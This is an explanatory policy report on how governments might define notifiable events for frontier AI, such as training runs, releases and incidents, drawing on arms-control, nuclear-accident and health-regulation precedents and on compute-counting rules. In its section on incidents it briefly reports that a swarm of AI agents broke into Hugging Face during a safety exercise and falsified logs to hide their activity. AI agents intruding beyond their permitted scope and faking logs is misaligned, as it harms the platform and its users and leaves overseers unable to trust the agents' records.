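# Defining notifiable events for frontier AI development

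## What notification is and how a frontier model is made

Notification between states means telling another government about an event it might otherwise misread. It became a regular part of diplomacy during the Cold War, when governments in both blocs feared that a military exercise near a border might hide an attack or be mistaken for one. Puscas (2024), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, traces the modern form to the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed to announce major military activities on a voluntary basis. Later arrangements cover missile tests, space launches and nuclear accidents. Researchers, and more recently the US and Chinese governments, have begun to ask whether something similar could work for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached at the time.

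A troop exercise has a date, a place and a headcount, so the Helsinki text could set 21 days' notice for manoeuvres above 25,000 troops. Notifiable events are harder to define in AI development, where it is unclear what has all three. A large training computation has a measurable size, but it may stop, restart and spread over several sites. The discovery that a model can help someone build a weapon may have a date but has no obvious size.

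A notifiable event is one that a state has agreed to announce to other states, before or after it happens. A notice is the message that one government sends another about the event. A trigger is the written condition under which a notice is due. The threshold is the number or level in the trigger that separates notifiable from non-notifiable events (at Helsinki, 25,000 troops). Lead time is the interval between a notice and the event it announces.

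### Notices, hotlines and company reports

A confidence-building measure is an agreed step that makes a state's conduct easier for others to understand without limiting its forces or technology. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) uses the term more broadly, and its repository of military measures also includes limits, such as bans on live-fire drills. Notification is one of the measures that only provide information. According to UNODA, states can adopt confidence-building measures without agreeing on the security situation or having equal capabilities. This is useful for two AI powers that differ on both counts. The measures are voluntary, so each government accepts only the ones it wants.

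The sender gives advance notice of an event to prevent alarm when the event becomes visible. Advance notice can only cover events that the sender plans, such as an exercise or a launch.

Accidents can be reported only after they happen, and the usual model for doing so is the *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident*, which the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted in 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. It applies when an accident releases, or probably will release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another state's safety. The state concerned must then report the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location "forthwith". The convention sets no numerical threshold, so officials have to judge under pressure whether an accident must be reported.

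A hotline is a channel that can carry a notice, but having one does not oblige anyone to send a notice. UNODA's repository accordingly lists advance notification, hotlines and points of contact as separate measures. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slow ordinary diplomatic communication was. Christian Ruhl recounts in Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* that Soviet diplomats in Washington had been handing their cables to a telegraph messenger and could only hope that he went straight to the Western Union office. Leaders used the hotline during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973.

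A company's report to its own regulator falls under domestic law. It can be compulsory and detailed, and can contain trade secrets, because no foreign government has to see it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, groups the duties that governments were then placing on AI companies into four categories: notifying the government before a frontier training run, describing their physical and cyber security, reporting large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and sharing safety test results. The American rules he described rested largely on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

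Early proposals for AI concentrated on hotlines, incidents and the exchange of good practice. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop hosted by OpenAI and a Berkeley laboratory. The workshop's list of measures includes crisis hotlines, incident sharing and joint testing exercises. Puscas offers ten candidate measures, from national AI strategies to a code of conduct for autonomous weapons. Neither list includes advance notice of a training run or a release. According to the workshop report, states are often reluctant to join security agreements that demand too much transparency about their capabilities. This reluctance is one likely reason for the omission. A drafter who wants advance notice therefore has to start from the military precedents and from how companies build models.

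### The life of a model, and who knows what

The stages below are in their usual order, though in practice they overlap. Each could be defined as a notifiable event, and at each stage a different group of people has the information needed for a notice.

Planning starts months or years before any large computation. The company decides how big a model to build, runs small experiments to predict how a bigger one will perform, reserves chips, and arranges buildings and electricity. Its executives and senior researchers know the whole plan, while chip suppliers, cloud providers and power companies each know part of it. A notice at this stage would give the most warning, but plans change. A company may shrink, split or cancel a project, and each change would require a correction, which might make the other side suspicious.

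Pretraining comes next and is usually the longest single computation in the process. A model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. There are often hundreds of billions of weights or more, and they start out random. The training software feeds in text a fragment at a time, compares the model's prediction of the next fragment with the real one, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of these fragments, or tokens, the result is a file of weights that holds most of what the model can do. Companies guard this file because anyone who has it and enough hardware can run the model.

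The size of the computation is its training compute, which engineers count in FLOP, or floating-point operations: single additions or multiplications. (The same letters sometimes stand for operations per second, which is the speed of a chip and a different quantity.) A common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens.

A model with one trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On 30,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run takes 10⁷ seconds, or a little under four months. For comparison, Belfield puts OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4 (2023) at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much.

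Pretraining is the stage that most resembles a troop exercise. It has a start date, one or more sites, and a size that the company can calculate in advance. The training team knows all three on the first day. A data-centre operator, if it is a separate firm, can see that the chips are busy and how much power they draw, but may not know what the customer is computing. The home government may know nothing. Belfield wrote in 2024 that until recently governments had learned of new cutting-edge models only from public announcements or from companies that chose to tell them earlier.

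A pretrained model is good at continuing text and unreliable at most other things. Post-training is the further training that makes it useful. Developers typically start with examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics and programming, the score can come from checking the answer or running the code. Developers can repeat this process with new tasks to produce several increasingly capable models from one pretrained model, without a new pretraining run to announce. Usually only the developer's staff know that this is happening. The work can run on the same chips as before, and where one round ends and the next begins depends largely on how the developer keeps its records.

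Evaluation means testing what the model can do, including whether it can help with cyberattacks or weapons. It happens during and after training, and the results often surprise the developer. Shoker and colleagues point out that a trained model's capabilities are not obvious and that further testing often reveals new ones. Belfield adds that people sometimes discover them only after deployment. The company's testers learn the results first, then its management, then any outside testers with access. These may include a government institute, which gives the state first-hand knowledge before the public has any. But according to Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, the White House accord that US companies signed in September 2026 seems to leave most safety testing to the companies.

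Internal deployment comes next, or at the same time, when the company's staff use the model to write software, run experiments or help build its successor. This can last for months, and some models are never released outside the company. Outsiders learn of it if the company tells them or someone leaks it. Internal deployment rarely has a clear starting date, since access tends to spread from a few researchers to whole departments.

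A limited release gives selected customers access to the model, often through an API (application programming interface). The customer's software sends a request to the company's servers, which run the model and return the output. The weights stay on those servers, so the company can keep logs, block certain uses or withdraw the model. The selected customers learn about the model immediately, and the press usually learns about it afterwards.

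General release extends this access to the public. In an open-weight publication, the company posts the weight file for anyone to download and run, and nobody can recall the copies. Both events have an exact date, and everyone, including foreign governments, learns of them at the same time. A notice that arrives after a release therefore adds almost nothing. An earlier notice can be useful, but the company can give it only as far ahead as it is sure of the release date, and companies often move those dates.

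Incidents are harder to place because they can happen before a model is released. In July 2026 a swarm of nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on computers without step-by-step direction) built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It happened during a safety exercise, and the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A trigger limited to models in public use would not have covered it. The developer also isn't always the first to know, since the victim may notice an intrusion before anyone has linked it to a model. Once a model's weights are public, there may be no company log to check.

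### From a company to a foreign government

A defence ministry that announces a military exercise already has the facts, because the army belongs to the state. Most developers of frontier models are private companies, so the company has to notify its home government before that government can notify a foreign one. Paul Triolo, who specialises in China and technology policy at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Washington and Beijing would each need a domestic system that makes major AI companies report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other country. He also expected the work to need dedicated technical staff. The same two steps apply to training runs and releases.

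A state cannot reliably announce what its companies have no duty to report, so the domestic trigger must be at least as broad as the international one. Delays also add up, so if a company has ten days to report and its government has another two to pass the news on, the foreign government may wait twelve. It may also be unclear which government is the home government when a company has its headquarters in one country and trains its model in another. The IAEA convention makes each state answerable for accidents at the facilities of "persons or legal entities under its jurisdiction or control", which includes private facilities, but two states could both fit that wording for the same AI company.

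The first step is currently weak in both the United States and China. Lee and Hedlin write that no US federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, although some states have passed incident-reporting laws. The White House accord sets no reporting duty or deadline. China's government has broad authority over its technology companies, but several bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration and the industry ministry, share oversight. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a fuller printing of the same essay, adds that some Chinese agencies lack technical capacity, while many of the best experts work in private research institutes that cannot compel a company to open its most advanced models or internal logs. Puscas notes that poor coordination between agencies, or simply a lack of time,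 has led states to submit incorrect declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention.

The second step exists only in outline. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported, from a White House fact sheet, that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up a "communication channel" for AI incidents. Days earlier, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had spoken of a notification system, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, and much of the press has called it a hotline. These three instruments carry different duties, and the public accounts did not define what counts as an incident. That definition and the question of who would staff each end of the channel were still open in November, when The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* previewed the next meeting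 between the two presidents.

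## How existing regimes define a notifiable event

Officials defining an AI incident or a notifiable training run can start from decades of written definitions in other fields. Governments have agreed to announce military exercises, missile launches, nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks. In each field, the drafters had to decide which class of event to cover, where to put the threshold, how much lead time to require, what a notice should contain, which events to exempt, and how the recipient could check the notice. States have rewritten the rules on military exercises several times since 1975 and have found ways around them.

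### Military exercises

The 25,000-troop rule in the Helsinki Final Act left large gaps. A state whose territory extended beyond Europe had to announce only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its European frontiers, so manoeuvres in most of the Soviet Union were exempt. A government that arranged a manoeuvre at short notice could announce it when it was able to. Inviting observers was optional, and nobody had a right to inspect.

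The same 35 states negotiated a stricter text at Stockholm between 1984 and 1986. They argued over its purpose for the first eighteen months, according to the U.S. State Department's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*. The Soviet side wanted general declarations, while NATO wanted concrete and verifiable measures. Moscow accepted on-site inspection only in the late summer of 1986. The threshold was the main East–West dispute of the last three days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*, and NATO settled for a higher figure than it had sought. Its military advisers did not expect the difference to matter much in practice. The figure was a compromise, and no one had derived it from the size of force needed for an attack.

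The *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986), from the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE, now the OSCE), requires notice of some military exercises. Land forces taking part in the same exercise "under a single operational command" must be notified if they include, at any time, at least 13,000 troops or 300 battle tanks, organised into a division or at least two brigades or regiments. The troop count includes support troops, so a state cannot leave them out to stay under the limit. The tank threshold covers exercises with few soldiers but many tanks. Amphibious landings and parachute drops have a lower threshold of 3,000 troops, presumably because they look more like the start of an attack.

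The state on whose territory the exercise takes place must give notice 42 days ahead, twice the Helsinki lead time, even if none of its own forces take part. The notice must give the exercise's name and purpose, the states involved, the level of command, the numbers of troops, tanks, artillery pieces and helicopters, the area with coordinates where appropriate, and the dates of each phase. By 15 November each year, every state also sends a calendar of the notifiable exercises it plans for the following year, with a 14-day window in which each should start. A state may not hold an exercise with more than 40,000 troops unless it was in the calendar, or one with more than 75,000 unless the state announced it a year before that calendar was due.

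States check compliance through observation and inspection. Once an exercise reaches 17,000 troops, the host must invite observers from all the other states. Any state that doubts another's compliance can demand an inspection. The inspected state must reply within 24 hours and admit the team within 36, even if it disputes the reasons for the request. Up to four inspectors then have 48 hours to carry out the inspection. No state has to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country, and it can keep inspectors away from sensitive sites.

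The Vienna Document, which succeeded the Stockholm text in 1990, kept this structure. Its 1992 edition lowered the notification threshold to 9,000 troops or 250 tanks and the observer threshold to 13,000 troops. The troop threshold for notification had fallen by almost two-thirds in 17 years. The 2011 edition keeps those figures and the 42-day notice period, with alternative triggers of 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces. Armies were also shrinking, and some states went a whole year without an exercise large enough to announce. In the OSCE's *Vienna Document Plus Decision No. 9/12* (2012), members agreed that a state in that position would announce one smaller exercise, chosen for its military significance.

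### Staying under the limit

Once a threshold is published, a government knows how large an exercise it can hold without attracting attention. Warsaw Pact military writers complained that NATO was exploiting this as soon as the Stockholm rules took effect. They pointed out that West Germany had planned four notifiable divisional exercises for 1987, down from seven the year before, and had cut others to between 10,000 and 12,000 troops. The same figures could also mean the rules were working as intended, since smaller exercises are less threatening.

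The best-known later case is Zapad 2017, a joint Russian and Belarusian exercise. Moscow declared 12,700 troops, 300 fewer than the 13,000 that require inviting observers under paragraph 47.4 of the Vienna Document. NATO (2017) gives the declared breakdown as 10,200 troops in Belarus, 2,000 of them Russian, and 2,500 in Russia. The number in Belarus exceeded the 9,000 that require notice, but Russia's contingent was at most 4,500, and according to NATO, Russia declined to give notice of the exercise.

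Estimates of Zapad 2017's true size vary widely. Nordwall (2017), in *NATO Challenges Russia on Scope of War Games*, reports NATO's claim of nearly 100,000 troops from the Arctic to eastern Ukraine, which Russia's ambassador disputed. The Strategist's *Zapad 2017* uses open sources to estimate about 48,000. Chatham House's *Five Things to Know About the Zapad-2017 Military Exercise* (2017) describes the true number as unconfirmed but almost certainly below the early Western reports. In Business Insider's *Russia just finished the Zapad military exercises that freaked out NATO* (2017), Dmitry Gorenburg, a researcher at the American institute CNA, called the official count for Belarus and nearby parts of Russia "probably fairly accurate" and added that Russia had been running many other official exercises nearby. If he is right, the dispute is largely about where one exercise ends and another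 begins. The phrase "single operational command" lets a government decide that in its own paperwork.

Zapad 2017 fits a wider pattern. According to War on the Rocks' *Beyond Zapad 2017*, Russia consistently declared its exercises to be just below the thresholds, and Russian officials later described them as far larger.

The Stockholm text and the later Vienna Document also require no advance notice of an exercise that comes as a surprise to the troops taking part. The state announces the exercise when it begins, and has to invite observers only if it lasts longer than 72 hours. The exemption lets commanders test readiness, which they cannot do if the date is known six weeks ahead. But it also covers the exercises most likely to frighten a neighbour. In late February 2014, as Russian forces were taking control of Crimea, Moscow ordered a snap readiness check of about 150,000 troops.

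The Vienna Document now has little practical effect. *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* (Rosa Hernández, 2023) describes how Russia withdrew in stages from practical participation. In 2021 Russia refused Ukraine's request under the document to explain its build-up near Ukraine, but accepted a Swiss inspection in two border regions. Early in 2022, before the full-scale invasion, it stopped hosting inspections, citing COVID-19. It then withheld its military data for 2023, saying that the Czech Republic had suspended its own commitments towards Russia and that Ukraine was refusing to take part. Sergei Shoigu, then defence minister, said that without trust the verification mechanism becomes a source of intelligence. Fifty of the 57 participating states still supplied their 2023 data by February, and four more supplied theirs late.

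After the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe collapsed, Arms Control Today described the Vienna Document as the last remaining piece of the continent's post-Cold War system of conventional arms control. According to Vindobona's *OSCE Security Conference in Vienna Seeks New Approaches to Arms Control* (2026), the OSCE's secretary general has since proposed modernising it by relying less on troop numbers and replacing the exchange of historical data with a shared, continuously updated picture of military activity.

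### Missile launches

Launch notices are much simpler. Under the agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1988, each side tells the other at least 24 hours before launching an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) or a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM). The type of missile determines whether a launch is notifiable, as the number of troops does for an exercise, and a single launch is enough. An earlier agreement, from 1971, had covered only launches that went beyond national territory in the direction of the other country, so each launch required a judgement about direction that the 1988 agreement made unnecessary.

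The notice contains the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will come down. It remains valid for four days from the planned date, and a government that postpones the launch within that period, or cancels it, need not send a correction. A similar rule for AI training runs would avoid many of the amendments that changing plans could produce. For a launch at sea, the sender need only name the body of water or the quadrant of the ocean (roughly a quarter of its area), which lets the recipient recognise a test without revealing where the submarine is.

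A missile launch is easy to define because it happens at one moment, involves one object and cannot be half done. It is hard to hide because early-warning satellites detect the intense heat of a large rocket engine soon after ignition, and radar can then track the missile. Governments also warn ships and aircraft away from areas where debris may fall, so a test is partly public before it starts. The recipient of a notice would see the launch anyway and mainly needs to know that it is a test, which a few lines can convey.

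These notices travel through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, which the two governments agreed to create in 1987 and opened the following year. Staff are on duty around the clock and exchange written messages in agreed formats, so the recipient can sort and translate a notice quickly. Leaders do not use the centers to talk, nor do diplomats use them to negotiate. Some researchers have proposed copying them for AI. A notice can reach a government without reaching the people who need it. In January 1995, Norway launched a scientific rocket that Russian radar crews took for a possible missile attack. Norway had told Moscow about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the crews.

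The voluntary Hague Code of Conduct, which states adopted in 2002, extends launch notices to many more countries and to space rockets. Each notice should give the general class of the vehicle, the launch area, the planned direction and the launch window. The code does not set a fixed lead time, define a ballistic missile or provide for inspections. China did not join at the start, but it signed a separate launch-notification agreement with Russia in 2009, so its objection was not to launch notices as such.

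Launch notices have also held up better than exercise notices. When Russia suspended New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in February 2023, it promised to keep sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement. New START has since expired, but the 1988 agreement does not depend on it. The notices have probably lasted because stopping them would gain Russia very little, since American satellites would detect the launches anyway, and would raise the risk of a false alarm for both sides.

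### Nuclear accidents

The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident leaves officials to judge how severe an accident is, but it lists the activities it covers: reactors anywhere, fuel-cycle and waste facilities, the transport and storage of nuclear fuel and waste, radioactive sources in medicine, industry and research, and nuclear power sources in spacecraft. Officials therefore know at once whether an accident is of a relevant kind, and have to judge only whether the release may cross a border and matter there. States don't have to report accidents with nuclear weapons, but they may.

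The state first sends a short message, then adds the presumed cause, the quantity and composition of the release, the weather, monitoring results and the protective measures it has taken. This lets a government report an accident while it still knows little about it. The state may also mark information as confidential. The convention includes no inspections, but other countries can sometimes detect the radiation from an accident. In April 1986, workers at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant, detected contamination from Chernobyl two days after the explosion, before the Soviet government had announced anything.

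The IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced a severity scale four years later. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) runs from 1, an anomaly, to 7, a major accident, with 0 for events of no safety significance. Raters consider harm to people and the environment, loss of radiological control inside the facility, and failures of safety systems, so a near miss can be rated even if nothing escaped. Each step represents roughly a tenfold increase in severity. A level 7 release is equivalent to more than several tens of thousands of terabecquerels of iodine-131 (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second). Participating states voluntarily report events at level 2 or above.

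INES rates severity on a numbered scale, but the final rating can take weeks. Japan's authorities first rated the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant at level 4 on 12 March 2011, then raised the rating to 5 on 18 March and to 7 on 12 April. A rule that required a notice only at level 7 would have produced one a month after the first rating. The scale is a tool for explaining events to the public, and the duty to report under the convention does not depend on it. Designers of an AI severity scale would also have to decide whether a grade should trigger a notice or follow it.

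### Disease outbreaks

The number of cases that makes an outbreak serious depends on the disease. Ten cases of influenza are routine, but a single case of smallpox would be a global emergency. The International Health Regulations, which the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) revised in 2005, therefore combine a list with a test, both in Annex 2.

The list contains smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. A state reports any case of these, whatever the number. For other events, including those with an unknown cause, officials ask four questions:

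- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment.

The pneumonia cases in Wuhan at the end of 2019 show how the test works with incomplete information. On 31 December the city's health commission announced 27 cases, seven of them severe. That share of severe cases, from a cause doctors could not identify, supports answering yes on serious impact. The event also counts as unusual, because the annex lists an unknown agent as an example. The risk of international spread was harder to judge that day. Wuhan was a large transport hub, but the commission had found no clear evidence that the disease passed between people. Travel restrictions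 were possible, given the response to SARS in 2003, but still speculative. Two yes answers are enough to require a notice, so one was due even with the other two questions unanswered.

Instead, according to the WHO's chronology, its office in China found the commission's statement on a public website. The WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, by which time there were 44 cases. The Regulations allow for this by letting the WHO act on unofficial reports and ask a government to confirm them, with 24 hours for a first reply. Their weak point is that the 24 hours a state has to notify the WHO start only once it has assessed the event. States are supposed to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, but an official who delays the assessment also delays the duty to notify.

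### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Event class | Threshold | Lead time | Required content | Exemptions | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki Final Act (1975) | Military manoeuvres in Europe | More than 25,000 troops | 21 days | Purpose, states, forces, area, dates | Areas over 250 km from European frontiers; less warning for manoeuvres arranged late | None; observers optional |
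| Stockholm Document (1986) | Exercises under one command, landings, troop transfers | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks; 3,000 troops for landings | 42 days | Command, troop and equipment numbers, area, phases | Surprise exercises: notice at the start | Observers from 17,000 troops; inspections |
| Vienna Document (2011) | As Stockholm | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, with equipment alternatives; 3,000 troops for landings | 42 days | As Stockholm, with more equipment types | As Stockholm | Observers from 13,000 troops; inspections |
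| US–Soviet launch agreement (1988) | ICBM and SLBM launches | One launch | 24 hours | Date, launch area, impact area | No correction for a delay within four days or a cancellation | Satellites and radar |
| Hague Code of Conduct (2002) | Ballistic missile and space launches | One launch | Not fixed | Class of vehicle, launch period, area, direction | Wholly voluntary | None in the code |
| Early Notification Convention (1986) | Accidents with a radioactive release | May cross a border and matter for another state's safety | None; "forthwith" afterwards | Nature, time, place; then cause, release, weather, measures | Nuclear weapons accidents: voluntary | Radiation monitors abroad |
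| INES (1990) | Nuclear and radiological events | Level 2 of 7 | None; reported afterwards | Rating and description | Wholly voluntary | None in the scale |
| International Health Regulations (2005) | Disease outbreaks and other health events | Any case of four diseases, or two of four questions | None; 24 hours after assessment | Cases, deaths, laboratory results, source, measures | None for a qualifying event | WHO queries based on unofficial reports |

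### Six tests of a usable event

The differences between these regimes suggest six tests for any event that a government might agree to announce.

A notifiable event should be discrete, meaning that two officials working separately from the same records should agree that it happened, that it was one event, and when it began. A launch easily meets this standard, and so does an exercise unless a government runs several at once. Outbreaks have no clear beginning, so the Health Regulations tie the deadline to the date of the official assessment.

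A notifiable event should also be defined by something countable, meaning a quantity that the sender can measure and the recipient can understand, such as the number of troops or tanks. Where no good number exists, drafters can use a list of named cases or a set of questions, as they did for disease. Numerical thresholds are easier to apply under pressure, but they also make it easier for a party to avoid notifying by staying just below them.

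Someone with a duty to report has to know about the event early enough for a notice to be useful. That means before the other side sees a planned event and draws its own conclusions, or before the effects of an accident reach the neighbour. The Fukushima accident would pass this test because the operators knew within hours that they had an emergency, but its final INES rating would fail.

Whether an event is visible from outside matters for two reasons. A rival that detects the event may misread it, which is the main reason to send a notice, and the rival can use the same evidence to check whether the notice is true. That evidence can be incomplete. Satellites can find tanks in a field but are much less useful for telling 12,700 soldiers from 13,000, so the Stockholm negotiators added inspectors.

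An event is significant only if it would change what another government believes or does. Thresholds only approximate this. A threshold of 9,000 troops, for example, is a proxy for the ability to threaten a neighbour, and it can become less accurate as weapons and tactics change. If the threshold is too low, governments receive notices they have no reason to read, and if it is too high, notices stop, as they did for some states before the OSCE's 2012 decision.

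Finally, giving notice should do little harm to the notifier. The harm may be military, though careful wording can reduce it, as with the vague location given for submarine launches. The harm may also be economic. In November 2021, South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and within days many countries had banned flights from the region. A government that expects this kind of response has a reason to delay reporting until it has more data.

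An event can be usable without passing all six, but the rule has to make up for each failure elsewhere. Nuclear accidents are not easily countable, so the convention relies on judgement, which leaves room for some argument over borderline cases. Exercises are only partly visible, so they require inspection, which Russia was able to stop when relations broke down. The hardest event to build a rule on would be one that rivals cannot see and that is damaging to disclose, because the sender then has a reason to stay silent and little fear of discovery. An outbreak in its first days comes close to this, and in Wuhan the WHO had to start from a statement on a city website.

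## Defining a training run as an event

A company can calculate the size of a pretraining run with one line of arithmetic before the run starts. Deciding which other computations belong to the same run is harder, and for recent models that decision can determine whether the company must file a notice.

### Estimating training compute

In symbols, the rule of thumb for pretraining is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

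where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens. The 6 comes from the way a model learns. Predicting the next token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 500 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens of text therefore needs 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.3 × 10¹³) = 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 10²⁶.

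The word "active" matters because many recent models, known as mixtures of experts, use only some of their parameters for each token. A model with two trillion parameters might use 250 billion at a time, so using the total in the formula would overstate its compute eightfold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act for developers, use the total in the formula but limit it to dense models, in which every parameter is active, so an agreement that copied the formula would need the same limit.

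The other method starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform in a second. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chip achieves, which is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At 40% utilisation, 30,000 of them would need about 97 days to perform the 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the example above. The company can measure its utilisation, but a foreign government has to guess it. If the government assumed 50%, it would estimate that the same 97-day run used 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

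Both methods need a counting convention. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a reporting rule for large training runs in the Federal Register (2024). The proposal counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. If a rule didn't specify this, counts of the same run could differ by a factor of two. The European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision. Chips often work about twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, so a company that switches to the lower precision can reach the threshold in about half the time on the same hardware.

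The Commission lets developers choose how to estimate compute, as long as the estimate is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. Near a threshold, this margin could let a company report 9.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in good faith for a run that used 1.2 × 10²⁶. Drafters could address this by requiring notice whenever the upper end of the estimate exceeds the threshold.

### What belongs to the run

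The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. California's 2025 frontier AI law (SB 53) and the proposed BIS rule both use 10²⁶. The US government never adopted the BIS rule, which rested on the executive order that President Trump revoked. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

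The drafter first has to decide whether to count compute for a single run or over the model's whole history. The BIS rule applied to any training run above 10²⁶ operations. It defined a run as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, which includes reinforcement learning, but it did not instruct companies to add successive runs together. A company that used 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining and 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning could have argued that these were two runs and that neither was reportable.

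SB 53 rules out that argument. Its definition, reproduced on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected set of examples. The EU total is also cumulative. The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with the large pretraining run and considers everything the same developer later does to it part of the same model.

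Cumulative counting also has a gap, because the developer gives notice only once, when a model's total training compute passes the threshold. The developer could then put an old model through a year of reinforcement learning and make it far more capable without having to give notice again. A rule between governments would need a further trigger, such as a new notice each time the developer has added a set amount of compute since the last one.

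In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes regulating the company rather than the model, because developers already change their models' weights almost weekly and researchers are working on models that learn continually. That may suit a domestic regulator, but it helps less with notices, which need an event with a date. The largest developers could, however, report a running total of training compute at fixed intervals.

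**Reinforcement learning and synthetic data.** In reinforcement learning, much of the compute goes into generating attempts, many of which teach the model little. A count of only the compute used to adjust the weights would miss most of this. The European Commission asks developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. For synthetic data (training examples written by a model), this includes the compute used to generate examples the developer discards. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The same reasoning would cover failed attempts in reinforcement learning. Compute used to train the separate models that score the attempts does not count, nor does compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data. A company could therefore lower its total by publishing its synthetic data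 first, but competitors could then train on it.

**Failed runs.** The Commission excludes compute that helps only through what people learn from it, such as exploratory research and experiments whose results the developer discards. This exclusion is large. Press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* indicate that most of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving customers. The exclusion makes sense in a law about models on the market, because a discarded experiment produces no such model. It is less suited to notification, because a three-month run looks the same from outside whether it fails or succeeds, and a rival could misread either. Runs above the threshold should therefore stay notifiable even if they fail, and the company should send a short follow-up when it abandons one.

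In **distillation**, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one, its parent. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the parent. This works well enough when the parent was covered by its own notice, but if the parent belongs to a foreign company and the developer collected its outputs through an API, the developer's government may receive no notice of a model close to the frontier.

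Anyone can download an open-weight model and continue training it. Under the EU guidelines, a company that does so takes on a developer's duties for the modified model once it has used more than a third of the original training compute. If the company does not know and cannot estimate the original figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission chose a proportion because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute with a larger model. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used a fixed figure. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, fine-tuning a covered model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations or more would have created a new covered model.

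A limit set as a proportion of the original model's compute becomes too high as models grow. If the original took 10²⁷ FLOP to train, a second company could add 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times the BIS rule's threshold for a new run, without notifying anyone. For notices between governments, the limit could be a third of the original compute or the threshold for a new run, whichever is lower. The second company's home government would send the notice.

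The table applies the three approaches to an invented model. It uses the narrow reading of the BIS rule, in which each stage is a separate run.

| Computation | FLOP | BIS rule, narrow reading | SB 53 | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 10²⁵ | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 × 10²⁵ | Separate run | Counts | Counts |
| Private synthetic data | 2 × 10²⁵ | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Counts |
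| Discarded experiments | 4 × 10²⁵ | Separate runs | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Training the parent model | 2 × 10²⁶ | Separate run | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| **Figure to compare with the threshold** | | **6 × 10²⁵** | **9 × 10²⁵** | **1.1 × 10²⁶** |

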